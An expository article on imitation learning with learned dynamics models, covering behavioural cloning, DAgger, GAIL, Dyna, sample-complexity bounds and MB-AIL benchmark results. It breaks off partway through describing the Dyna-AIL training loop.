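# Imitation Learning with Simulated Rollouts from a Learned Model: Data Savings and Model Bias

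## Imitation learning, learned models and the Dyna idea

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. It suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can specify, such as driving a car or handling objects with a robot arm. In one version, the program also learns to predict how its surroundings respond to each action, then practises partly in the world and partly on its own predictions. Practising on predictions requires no further interaction with the world, but the predictions can be wrong. This mix of real and simulated practice goes back to Dyna, an architecture that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published in 1991 for reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward.

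### States, actions and demonstrations

When a driver steers a car along a road, the car is always in some *state*, which includes its position in the lane, its heading, its speed and the bend ahead. The driver chooses an *action*, here an angle of the steering wheel, and the car moves into its next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. The number of steps in an episode is called the *horizon*, written $H$. If the driver makes five steering decisions a second, a 20-second drive has a horizon of 100.

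A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of states and the expert's action in each. It contains no rewards and does not mark any moment as more important than another, so the learner has only the expert's choices to learn from.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which treats each recorded pair of state and action as a labelled example and fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. The learner never acts during training. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) described an early success, a neural network named ALVINN that steered a modified Chevy van using a video camera and a laser rangefinder. It needed less than five minutes of human driving as training data.

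### Why small mistakes compound

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model will be used on examples like the ones it was trained on. A driving policy breaks that assumption because its actions affect which states come next. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few views from the edge of the road. If a policy trained to imitate the recordings drifts a little to the right, the view becomes slightly unfamiliar, the steering gets slightly worse, and the car drifts further. The mismatch between the states in the demonstrations and the states the learner reaches is called *covariate shift*.

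Some arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Take a task of 100 steps and a policy with a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step. If a mistake costs only the step on which it happens, the policy loses $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ steps per episode on average. Now suppose that a mistake ruins its own step and every later one. Step $t$ is then lost whenever a mistake has occurred at or before $t$, which has probability $1 - 0.999^t$, and the average loss is

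$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 4.9 \text{ steps.}$$

That is 49 times as much, from the same error rate. About nine in ten episodes still contain no mistake, but roughly half of each remaining episode is lost. If episodes are lengthened to 200 steps, the first figure doubles to 0.2, while the second rises almost fourfold, to 18.8.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived the general result, which bounds the learner's loss by a quantity that grows with the square of the horizon $H$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that if a policy departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the states the expert visits, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, then the policy's total loss exceeds the expert's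 by at most $H^2\epsilon$. For the 100-step task, this bound is 10 steps, about twice the actual loss. They also point to constructed problems in which the extra loss grows with the square of the horizon, so no proof could remove the square in general.

How much harm mistakes do in a particular task depends on whether they are recoverable. Ross and colleagues measure this with $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself loses at most $uH\epsilon$. On a wide, straight road $u$ is small, since a competent driver straightens the car within a second or two. On a cliff road $u$ can approach $H$, and the bound is again quadratic in $H$.

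The same drift appears in agents built on language models. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied agents that fix bugs over many turns of reading files, running commands and editing code. Two student models had learned by behavioural cloning from the recorded work of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers took ten bug-fixing problems, generated 50 runs for each model, and converted each run's history up to each turn into a list of numbers representing its content. They then computed the Fréchet distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of such points lie, between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, climbed sharply until turn 30 and then rose steadily. Random subsets of the expert's own runs stayed close to one another, which rules out ordinary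 variation between runs as the cause. However, a student that fixed the bug by an unusual route would also count as distant, so the curve shows how the shift grows but not how many failures it causes.

### Two classic remedies

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, presents three foundational approaches to imitation: behavioural cloning and two methods that let the learner act during training. One of these two is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), from Ross and colleagues. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The learner then drives, and the expert labels each state the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats the cycle. After enough rounds, the dataset includes views from the edge of the road, each labelled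 with the correct action for steering back.

One test of DAgger used the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a track that floats in space so that a badly steered kart falls off. With behavioural cloning, more laps from the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed a recovery from a mistake. With DAgger, each round of training added one lap of about 1,000 data points. The policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the data held no examples of getting free.

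DAgger requires the expert's continued attention, and labelling states one by one is awkward for long tasks. In Lauffer and colleagues' adaptation, the student begins a bug fix, the expert model takes over at a random turn, and the student trains only on the expert's part. Before this further training, their larger student solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. Training on another 3,000 complete expert runs raised that to 36.0%, while training on a mixture of 961 takeovers and 961 complete runs raised it to 39.0% with about a third fewer recordings. In both cases the researchers kept only runs that passed the software's tests, an extra signal that pure imitation lacks.

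Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, needs no further help from the expert once the demonstrations exist. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from a policy's *state-action distribution*, also called its occupancy, meaning how often the policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

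Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy everywhere has reproduced the expert. With a handful of demonstrations nobody can compare the two distributions entry by entry. GAIL trains a classifier, the *discriminator* $D$, to tell them apart, and trains the policy to defeat it:

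$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)+\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a)\Big)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi).$$

The discriminator's output $D(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy. The inner maximisation raises $D$ on the learner's pairs and lowers it on the expert's, and the outer minimisation changes the policy so that its pairs score lower. In effect, the policy receives a reward of $-\log D(s,a)$ at each step. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, favours some randomness in the policy, though Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their tasks. For the best possible discriminator, the sum equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which measures how much they differ and is zero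 only when they are the same.

Why should this help with covariate shift? Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give a useful decomposition. The ideal discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+\varphi(s,a)\,\psi(s)},\qquad \varphi=\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad \psi=\frac{p(s\mid\pi_E)}{p(s\mid\pi)}.$$

The ratio $\varphi$ compares the two policies' actions in a given state, while $\psi$ compares how often they visit that state. Behavioural cloning matches only actions. Because of $\psi$, a car at the edge of the road gets a poor reward even if its steering at that moment is fine, and over many episodes the policy learns to avoid the edge.

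To train the two parts, GAIL repeatedly runs the current policy in the environment, updates the discriminator on the resulting state-action pairs and the expert's, and improves the policy against the new discriminator. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On the hardest, a humanoid body learning to move, GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, cloning scored 51 with four demonstrations and GAIL scored 3,614. Even with 18 demonstrations, cloning scored only 1,949. On a simple arm-reaching task, however, cloning did better than GAIL from the same data.

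GAIL needs few expert demonstrations, but Ho and Ermon report that it took about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from rewards. They expected methods that use a model of the environment to need less interaction.

### Dyna: practising in a learned model

A *learned model*, in this setting, is a trained predictor of the next state from the current state and action. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, had already reported results with a single process that worked alternately on the world and on such a model. He set out the architecture the next year in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*. The loop has four parts:

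1. Act in the real environment, and record the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. Update the policy from that real step.
3. Update the model from the same step.
4. Practise: pick a state and an action, take the outcome that the model predicts, and update the policy as if the step had been real. Repeat this $n$ times before acting again.

In the best-known version, Dyna-Q, the policy comes from a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated future reward for each action in each state. Real and simulated steps alter the table by the same rule,

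$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\alpha$ the size of the adjustment. Only the origin of $r$ and $s'$ differs.

Sutton and Barto (2022), in *Planning and Learning*, illustrate the gain with a maze of 47 cells and a single reward at the goal. A program with no simulated practice took about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps per real step it took about five episodes, and with 50 it took three. Without simulated practice, information about the reward spreads back from the goal by only one cell per episode, because each cell's estimate is updated from its neighbour's only when the program next passes through. Practice in the model spreads that information through much of the maze while the program is still near the start.

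Kaelbling (1996) reports in *Dyna* that, in a larger grid maze with 3,277 states, Q-learning, which uses no model, took 531,000 real steps and Dyna took 62,000. Dyna used about an eighth of the experience but nearly six times the computation, making about 3.1 million updates compared with 531,000 for Q-learning. This tradeoff is good when each real step requires moving a robot and an update takes only a moment of processor time.

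Both mazes favour the method because a given move from a given cell always has the same result, so a table of stored outcomes is exactly right about any move the program has tried. A neural network that predicts a hopping robot's next state may be wrong even about actions it was trained on. Sutton already allowed for "ofttimes incorrect world models" in his 1991 abstract, and a policy that practises in a faulty model learns from its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones.

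Dyna as Sutton described it also needs a reward, which demonstrations do not contain. GAIL's discriminator can supply one because it scores any state-action pair, real or predicted. *Dyna-AIL* (Saxena, Sivanandan and Mathur, 2019) combines the two methods in this way to reduce interaction with the environment.

### Two budgets

Imitation learning requires expert time and real interaction. Experts need time to give demonstrations and to provide the labels that DAgger requires. *Real interaction* means the steps that the learner takes in the actual environment, which require machines and supervision and, on a road, risk a crash. Most experiments in this field use benchmark physics simulators in place of the actual environment, so steps in those simulators count as real interaction, and only steps inside the learned model count as simulated. Behavioural cloning needs no real interaction, while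 GAIL can learn from very few demonstrations but can need a great deal of real interaction.

A model most directly affects how much real interaction the learner needs. A *simulated rollout*, a trajectory produced by running the policy inside the model, requires only computation, and each real step can contribute to many rollouts. Baram and colleagues use a differentiable model to calculate how a change in the learner's actions will alter the states it reaches later, which a learner without a model has to estimate from many noisy trials. The policy can therefore learn from each trajectory how an early action affected a later score. Their algorithm still gathers its trajectories in the real environment but needs fewer of them.

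The argument that a learned model saves demonstrations is less direct. A recording of good driving shows where the expert goes but little of what happens after a steering mistake. A model of the car's motion can learn this from other data, including the learner's own poor driving, because that data need not come from an expert. The learner can then use the model to work out which actions lead back to the states in the demonstrations, so the expert does not have to demonstrate every recovery.

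But GAIL gains much the same knowledge from practice in the real environment, which complicates any claim about savings. On Hopper with four demonstrations, Baram and colleagues' model-based method scored 3,670, against GAIL's 3,614 and cloning's 51, so nearly all of the improvement over cloning was available without a model. Showing that a model saves demonstrations requires comparing a model-based learner with one that has practised in the real environment, because a comparison with cloning alone credits the model with the benefits of practice.

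## Deciding whether a learned model will save data

A learned model takes work to build and will contain errors, so it helps to know beforehand how much data it could save. Theorists measure data requirements by *sample complexity*, the number of examples an algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence. Imitation learning has two such counts, the number of demonstrations, $N$, and the number of episodes of real interaction, $K$. The *imitation gap*, $g$, measures accuracy here. It is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. The learner never sees this reward, which is used only to evaluate the finished policy.

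In most results, the data needed grow as either $1/g$ or $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the gap. Halving the gap doubles the data at the first rate and quadruples it at the second, where going from a gap of 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much. The notation $\tilde O(\cdot)$ means "at most on the order of", with constants and logarithmic factors left out. An engineer can therefore use these results to see how data needs grow, but not to calculate how many demonstrations to record for a particular robot.

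### What cloning needs

Behavioural cloning selects one policy from a *policy class* $\Pi$, the set of policies that the learner's network can represent. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed the common version that picks the policy giving the highest probability to the expert's recorded actions. Suppose that the class contains the expert's policy and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

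$$g\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. With total reward between 0 and 1, a million policies and 95% confidence, a guaranteed gap of 0.05 takes about 2,800 demonstrations. With a trillion policies it takes about 5,000. Many tasks need far fewer, because the formula has to cover the worst task that fits the assumptions. A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so the theory replaces $|\Pi|$ with a count of the meaningfully different ones.

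This is consistent with the quadratic growth with the horizon that Ross and Bagnell derived, because their result takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the cloned policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode, which depends on $N$ and $|\Pi|$ but not directly on $H$. A departure lowers the total reward by at most $R$, which equals $H$ if the reward at each step can be as high as 1, so the gap grows in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes did not earn more total reward, the gap did not grow with the horizon.

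The improvement depends on using the same network at every step, as most practical systems do. If each step has a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$, and the dependence on $H$ becomes quadratic again.

Experts who vary their choices are harder to copy. If a driver passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the learner has to estimate how often the driver does each. The main term in the bound becomes $\sqrt{\sigma_c^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N}$, where $\sigma_c^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the reward that follows. The number of demonstrations needed therefore grows as $1/g^2$.

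### What a perfect model could save

A learned model can save no more data than the exact dynamics would. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, studied learning with known dynamics for tasks with a finite number of states $|S|$ and a separate rule at each step. Cloning's gap there is on the order of $|S|H^2/N$. Their algorithm MIMIC-MD, which knows the dynamics, reduces the gap by a factor of at least $\sqrt H$, and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below the order of $|S|H/N$. Ignoring constants, a perfect model cuts the demonstrations needed for a 100-step task by a factor of at least 10 and at most about 100.

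MB-TAIL, an algorithm from *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023), has to learn the dynamics by exploring. For deterministic experts, it needs $\tilde O(H^{3/2}|S|/g)$ demonstrations, which keeps the saving of $\sqrt H$. This saving requires many episodes of real interaction, $\tilde O(H^3|S|^2|A|/g^2)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. In a maze of 47 cells with four moves, $|S|^2|A|$ is 8,836, while the demonstration bound contains only $|S|=47$.

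The exchange is most attractive where mistakes are permanent. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) examined tasks with bad states that earn nothing and lead only to other bad states, like the foot of a cliff. On the hardest of these tasks, the gap between the expert's performance and that of any method that learns from recordings alone grows with $H^2$, where $H$ is the horizon. The gap for TV-AIL, their adversarial method, barely grew with the horizon in tests of up to 1,000 steps.

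In other tasks, a learned model cannot save data. Foster and colleagues constructed one with two states and two possible expert policies, in which no algorithm can guarantee a gap below the order of $H/N$. This holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, can practise, can question the expert and can easily recover from mistakes. The learner lacks only the knowledge of which policy the expert follows, which a model of the environment cannot provide.

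Knowing the reward is not enough either. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) constructs two-step tasks with about $X$ states in which the learner knows the reward exactly but still needs on the order of $X/g$ episodes. The learner knows which states are good but not which actions lead to them, and it must find those actions either by trying them or by asking the expert.

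### How MB-AIL divides the work

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extend this division of labour beyond small tables of states. Their algorithm, MB-AIL, searches a *reward class* $\mathcal R$ for a reward and a *model class* $\mathcal P$ for the dynamics, and computes a policy from the two instead of searching a policy class for the expert directly. A reward for staying near the middle of the lane can be very simple, even though the steering that earns it at every speed and on every bend is complicated. MB-AIL needs demonstrations to learn the reward and real interaction to learn the model.

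Starting from a policy that acts at random, MB-AIL repeats four steps. In round $k$:

1. Run the previous policy $\pi_{k-1}$ for one real episode, and add the episode to the dataset $\mathcal D_k$.
2. Update the reward. Every candidate reward $r$ has a loss, the learner's total reward in the new episode minus the average total in the $N$ demonstrations:
$$L_{k-1}(r)=G_r(\tau_{k-1})-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}G_r(\tau^E_n).$$
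Here $G_r(\tau)$ is the sum of $r$ over all the steps of episode $\tau$, $\tau_{k-1}$ is the new episode, and $\tau^E_n$ is the $n$th demonstration. A low loss means that $r$ favours the expert. The new reward $r_k$ comes from a *no-regret* algorithm, whose average loss approaches that of the best single reward chosen in hindsight.
3. Keep every model that explains the real data nearly as well as the best one:
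$$\mathcal P_k=\Big\{P\in\mathcal P:\sum_{\mathcal D_k}\log P(s'\mid s,a)\;\ge\;\max_{\tilde P\in\mathcal P}\sum_{\mathcal D_k}\log \tilde P(s'\mid s,a)-\beta\Big\}.$$
$P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that model $P$ gives to the next state $s'$, and $\tilde P$ ranges over the competing models. The margin $\beta$ sets how much worse a model may do. With $\beta=3$, a model stays until the data are about 20 times less likely under it than under the best model.
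4. Choose the policy and the plausible model that together promise the highest total reward:
$$(\pi_k,P_k)=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;P\in\mathcal P_k}V^{\pi}_{P,r_k}(s_1),$$
where $V^{\pi}_{P,r_k}(s_1)$ is the expected total of $r_k$ when policy $\pi$ starts from state $s_1$ in model $P$.

After $K$ rounds, MB-AIL returns a mixture of all its policies and picks one at random at the start of each episode.

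The optimism in step 4 drives exploration. Suppose one plausible model predicts that the car can take a bend at full speed. If the prediction is right, the resulting policy is good. If it is wrong, the next real episode contradicts it and the model soon drops out of $\mathcal P_k$. The learner improves either way, but it may have to act on the model's most overoptimistic errors in the real environment, which is harmless when that environment is a simulator but could be dangerous on a road.

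### The bounds and their symbols

Li and colleagues scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that MB-AIL reaches a gap of $g$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using

$$N=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\sigma_E^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{g^2}+\frac{\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{g}\right)$$

demonstrations and

$$K=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1+\sigma^2 d\,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)+\sigma^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{g^2}+\frac{d\,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)+\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{g}\right)$$

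episodes of real interaction. $|\mathcal R|$ and $|\mathcal P|$ stand for the effective sizes of the two classes, which the theorem measures with covering and bracketing numbers, two ways of counting functions that differ appreciably. $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward from one episode to the next, under whichever reward in the class makes it largest. $\sigma^2$ is the largest such variance for any policy the planner might choose. The *eluder dimension* $d$ is roughly the number of times in a row that a new state-action pair can expose a model error that all the earlier pairs left hidden.

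The bound on $N$ does not depend on the policy class, and it depends on the horizon only through logarithms and the scaling of the reward. If only one reward is possible, $\log|\mathcal R|$ is zero, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, and the learner needs no demonstrations. The lone 1 in the bound on $K$ comes from the no-regret update and remains even if nothing in the task is random.

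Which term dominates $N$ depends on how consistent the expert's results are, because $\sigma_E^2/g^2$ exceeds $1/g$ only when $\sigma_E^2$ exceeds $g$. If the expert's total reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the target gap is 0.05, $\sigma_E^2/g^2$ is 4 and $1/g$ is 20. The slow $1/g^2$ rate then matters only if the target gap is much smaller.

The paper also gives lower bounds, which apply to every imitation algorithm. The main terms are

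$$N=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\sigma_E^2}{g^2}\right),\qquad K=\Omega\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2\log^2|\mathcal P|\;e^{-N}}{g^2}\right),$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least on the order of". The proof uses a task whose first action leads either to a state where the learner can earn reward or to a dead end. Interaction reveals which first actions succeed. Demonstrations reveal that as well as the reward, which explains the factor $e^{-N}$: with enough demonstrations, the learner can copy the expert's first action and has no need to explore. The factor shrinks extremely fast. With 64 demonstrations it is about $10^{-28}$, and this term no longer requires any interaction. A further term in the theorem fades more slowly with $N$, but it shrinks as the target gap does. Li and colleagues describe MB-AIL as near-optimal in its interaction, and this applies only when demonstrations are very scarce.

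One weakness in the claim that MB-AIL needs fewer demonstrations than cloning is that it compares two upper bounds, $\log|\mathcal R|$ and $\log|\Pi|$, and neither logarithm appears in the corresponding $1/g^2$ lower bound. Viano and colleagues do prove a lower bound that contains such a logarithm. In tasks with deterministic experts, every method that learns only from recordings needs a number of demonstrations at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate experts, even though two value functions, which give the expected future reward of each action, cover all the tasks. But the algorithm that they show can avoid this limit queries the expert during practice and learns no model.

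### Separating the model from the practice

Little of MB-AIL's saving in demonstrations over cloning comes from its model. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, analysed OPT-AIL, which updates its reward in the same way but learns no model. It fits a function $Q(s,a)$, like the one in Dyna-Q, directly to recorded real steps, and favours optimistic estimates so that it explores. On Li and colleagues' scale, OPT-AIL needs $\tilde O(\log|\mathcal R|/g^2)$ demonstrations, so that number also depends on the reward class and not on the policy class. MB-AIL's bound has an extra factor $\sigma_E^2$, which is at most 1. Since both algorithms compare the learner with the expert in the same way, that factor probably comes more from a finer analysis than from the model.

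The two differ more in their bounds on real interaction. OPT-AIL's bound is $\tilde O(H^2d'\log(|\mathcal R||\mathcal Q|)/g^2)$, where $\mathcal Q$ is the class of $Q$-functions and $d'$ is related to the eluder dimension. The main term of MB-AIL's bound is $\tilde O(\sigma^2 d\log|\mathcal P|/g^2)$, which has $\sigma^2$ in place of $H^2$. For a 100-step task, $H^2$ is 10,000. The actual saving could be much smaller, because these too are upper bounds and $d$ and $d'$ measure different things.

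Methods without a model are also still improving. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an algorithm that learns no model can achieve a rate of $1/g$ for both demonstrations and interaction, even when the expert acts randomly. The rate applies to a modified objective that penalizes large rewards and straying from a reference policy, so the result does not contradict the lower bounds for ordinary imitation.

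### Where randomness favours cloning

Li and colleagues compare how many demonstrations cloning and MB-AIL need when the expert, the environment, both or neither behave randomly. The table gives the main terms.

| Expert | Environment | Cloning | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | $\sigma_c^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/g^2$ | $\sigma_E^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/g^2$ |
| Random | Deterministic | $\sigma_c^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/g^2$ | $\sigma_E^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/g^2$ |
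| Deterministic | Random | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/g$ | $\sigma_E^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/g^2$ |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/g$ | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/g$ |

The rates differ only for a deterministic expert in a random environment. An example is a driver who always makes the same correction at the same position on a road with gusting wind. Cloning has to learn only the correction, and the recorded action is exactly right however hard the wind blows. MB-AIL has to estimate the driver's average total reward from drives whose rewards vary with the wind, and the error of that average shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of drives. The two variances reflect this difference, since $\sigma_c^2$ counts only the expert's choices and $\sigma_E^2$ also includes the environment's randomness.

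Cloning has a faster rate, but it needs fewer demonstrations only when the target gap is small enough. For example, if total reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, then $\sigma_E^2=0.04$. Ignoring constants, cloning then needs fewer demonstrations once the target gap is below about 0.04 if the reward and policy classes are equally large. If $\log|\mathcal R|$ is a tenth of $\log|\Pi|$, the gap must be below about 0.004.

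Li and colleagues tested both factors on a 9-by-9 grid with a single demonstration. They first divided the grid into regions whose cells shared one reward. Practice did about as well as cloning when each cell had its own reward, and much better when the regions were larger. They then varied the chance that a move went in the intended direction from 45% to 75%, and practice beat cloning throughout. One demonstration leaves most cells unvisited, and the cloned policy acted at random in those cells. The practising learner updated a table of $Q$-values from real moves, so these results support practice and a simple reward but are not evidence for a learned model.

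### The MuJoCo tests

For harder tasks, Li and colleagues replaced the set of plausible models with seven neural networks. The algorithm runs the policy in each network, keeps the simulated rollout with the highest total reward, and trains the policy on it. They tested this version in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and a humanoid. Every method received 64 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over three random seeds.

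| Task | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 |

MB-AIL and OPT-AIL score almost the same on Hopper and Walker2d. On Humanoid, MB-AIL reaches 99% of the expert's score and OPT-AIL reaches 34%. The paper reports that MB-AIL needs about 60,000 steps of real interaction "to reach optimal performance" on Hopper, compared with about 210,000 for OPT-AIL. The corresponding figures are about 120,000 and 320,000 on Walker2d, and about 90,000 and 220,000 on Humanoid.

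The step counts can be compared directly only if both methods reach the same performance. On Hopper they nearly do, so a saving of about 3.5 times is a fair reading. On Walker2d, OPT-AIL finishes 69 points higher than MB-AIL, so a strict comparison would count its steps only until it first passed MB-AIL's score of 4,170. On Humanoid, the ratio of 2.4 compares MB-AIL, which nearly matches the expert at 5,816 points, with OPT-AIL, which falls far short at 2,014. MB-AIL presumably passed 2,014 before its 90,000th step, so its saving up to that score should be larger than 2.4 times. Its saving up to 5,816 is unknown because OPT-AIL never reached that score. The paper sets no common target score at which to compare the two methods' step counts.

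These results concern only real interaction. Every method had the same 64 demonstrations, so the tests cannot show whether MB-AIL would need fewer than OPT-AIL. GAIL's low scores are also hard to interpret, because GAIL matched its expert on a humanoid in Ho and Ermon's own tests. The later runs may have stopped sooner, though the implementations and experts also differ. Runs with little interaction favour methods that learn quickly and reveal little about how well slower methods would eventually perform.

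Li and colleagues also varied the sizes of the networks to check whether the reward is simpler than the policy. The task was Walker2d, as the standard score of 4,170 shows. Cutting the width of the reward network from 256 units to 128 lowered the score to 4,110, and removing one of its two layers lowered it to 4,125. Cutting the policy network from 1,024 units to 256 lowered it to 705. They conclude that the reward class is much smaller than the policy class.

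The cloning baseline weakens that conclusion, because it also used a two-layer network with 256 units and scored 2,697 on Walker2d. A network of that size can therefore represent a policy that scores almost four times as high as the one MB-AIL found with it, so at least part of the collapse must come from the difficulty of training a small policy network with MB-AIL. A wider network might also have improved the cloning baseline. The paper's list of settings gives 512 units for both the policy and the discriminator, which matches neither standard size in the ablation.

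### Choosing a method

Cloning is the natural method to try first because it needs no real interaction. Training it on a quarter, a half and all of the demonstrations shows whether more would help. If the score is still rising, recording more may be the easiest way to improve it. If the score has levelled off far below the expert's, as it did with the near-identical laps in Super Tux Kart, more similar demonstrations will probably not help. The learner then needs practice or corrections.

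In theory, staying with cloning is the better choice when the expert is consistent, the environment is random and the network can represent what the expert does. Viano and colleagues tested the last condition on four control tasks, with ten demonstrations and an expert network of 64 units per layer. Cloning did well on all four when the learner's network was the same size as the expert's, but both cloning and DAgger got worse as they shrank it towards two units. Performance fell much less with their own algorithm, OVI, which queries the expert about states the learner reaches and estimates the value of each action. A team with a small network and an available expert might therefore try OVI before building a model.

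Training without a learned model makes sense when real steps are quick to collect. The 150,000 steps that MB-AIL saved on Hopper would take 15 seconds in a simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second, too little time to justify training seven extra networks. Starting with a better policy and reward can also reduce interaction. Most analyses assume that adversarial imitation begins with a random policy and a random reward, but *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) analyzes training both on the demonstrations first.

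A learned model is most promising when real steps are hard to collect and the dynamics are simpler than the expert's behaviour. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) makes a similar argument about models that infer the action from two successive states, and studies it in mazes. In a maze, a step to the left has the same effect almost everywhere, but the correct route depends on the whole layout and the goal. The dynamics can also be more complex than the behaviour. Folding a cloth may take a few standard movements, but the cloth's motion is very hard to predict. Performance also depends on the model's accuracy, and in Li and colleagues' grid it fell as the share of wrongly modelled states grew.

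Whether a learned model is worth using can depend on how much human supervision practice requires. At five decisions a second, OPT-AIL's 210,000 steps on Hopper would correspond to nearly 12 hours of driving, and MB-AIL's 60,000 to a little over three. If a safety driver has to sit in the car throughout, the same person could use those three hours to record 600 demonstrations of 20 seconds each. The model saves more than eight hours compared with practice without one, but MB-AIL also has to outperform a policy cloned with 600 more demonstrations, preferably including recoveries from mistakes.

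## Setting up the training loop

Imitation learning with a learned model involves training the policy, the model, and whatever supplies the reward. Each can learn from real steps, simulated steps, or both. Dyna-AIL (Saxena et al., 2019) is a simple design that adds Dyna's simulated practice to GAIL. Most other designs differ from it mainly in which parts learn from simulated steps.

### Dyna-AIL step by step

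Dyna-AIL begins with a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and discriminator, and an empty *replay buffer*, which will store the learner's real experience. It then repeats seven operations:

1. Run the current policy $\pi$ in the real environment and record the trajectories, $\tau_i$.
2. Add them to the buffer $B$, which also holds steps from earlier rounds.
3. Update the discriminator $D$ to raise
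$$\hat{\mathbb E}_{\tau_i}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\hat{\mathbb E}_{\tau_E}\big[\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\big].$$
The first average runs over the new real trajectories and the second over the demonstrations, $\tau_E$. As in GAIL, $D$ estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner.
4. Update the policy on the same real trajectories to lower
$$\hat{\mathbb E}_{\tau_i}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\log D(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$
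5. Train the model $f$ on the buffer to minimise
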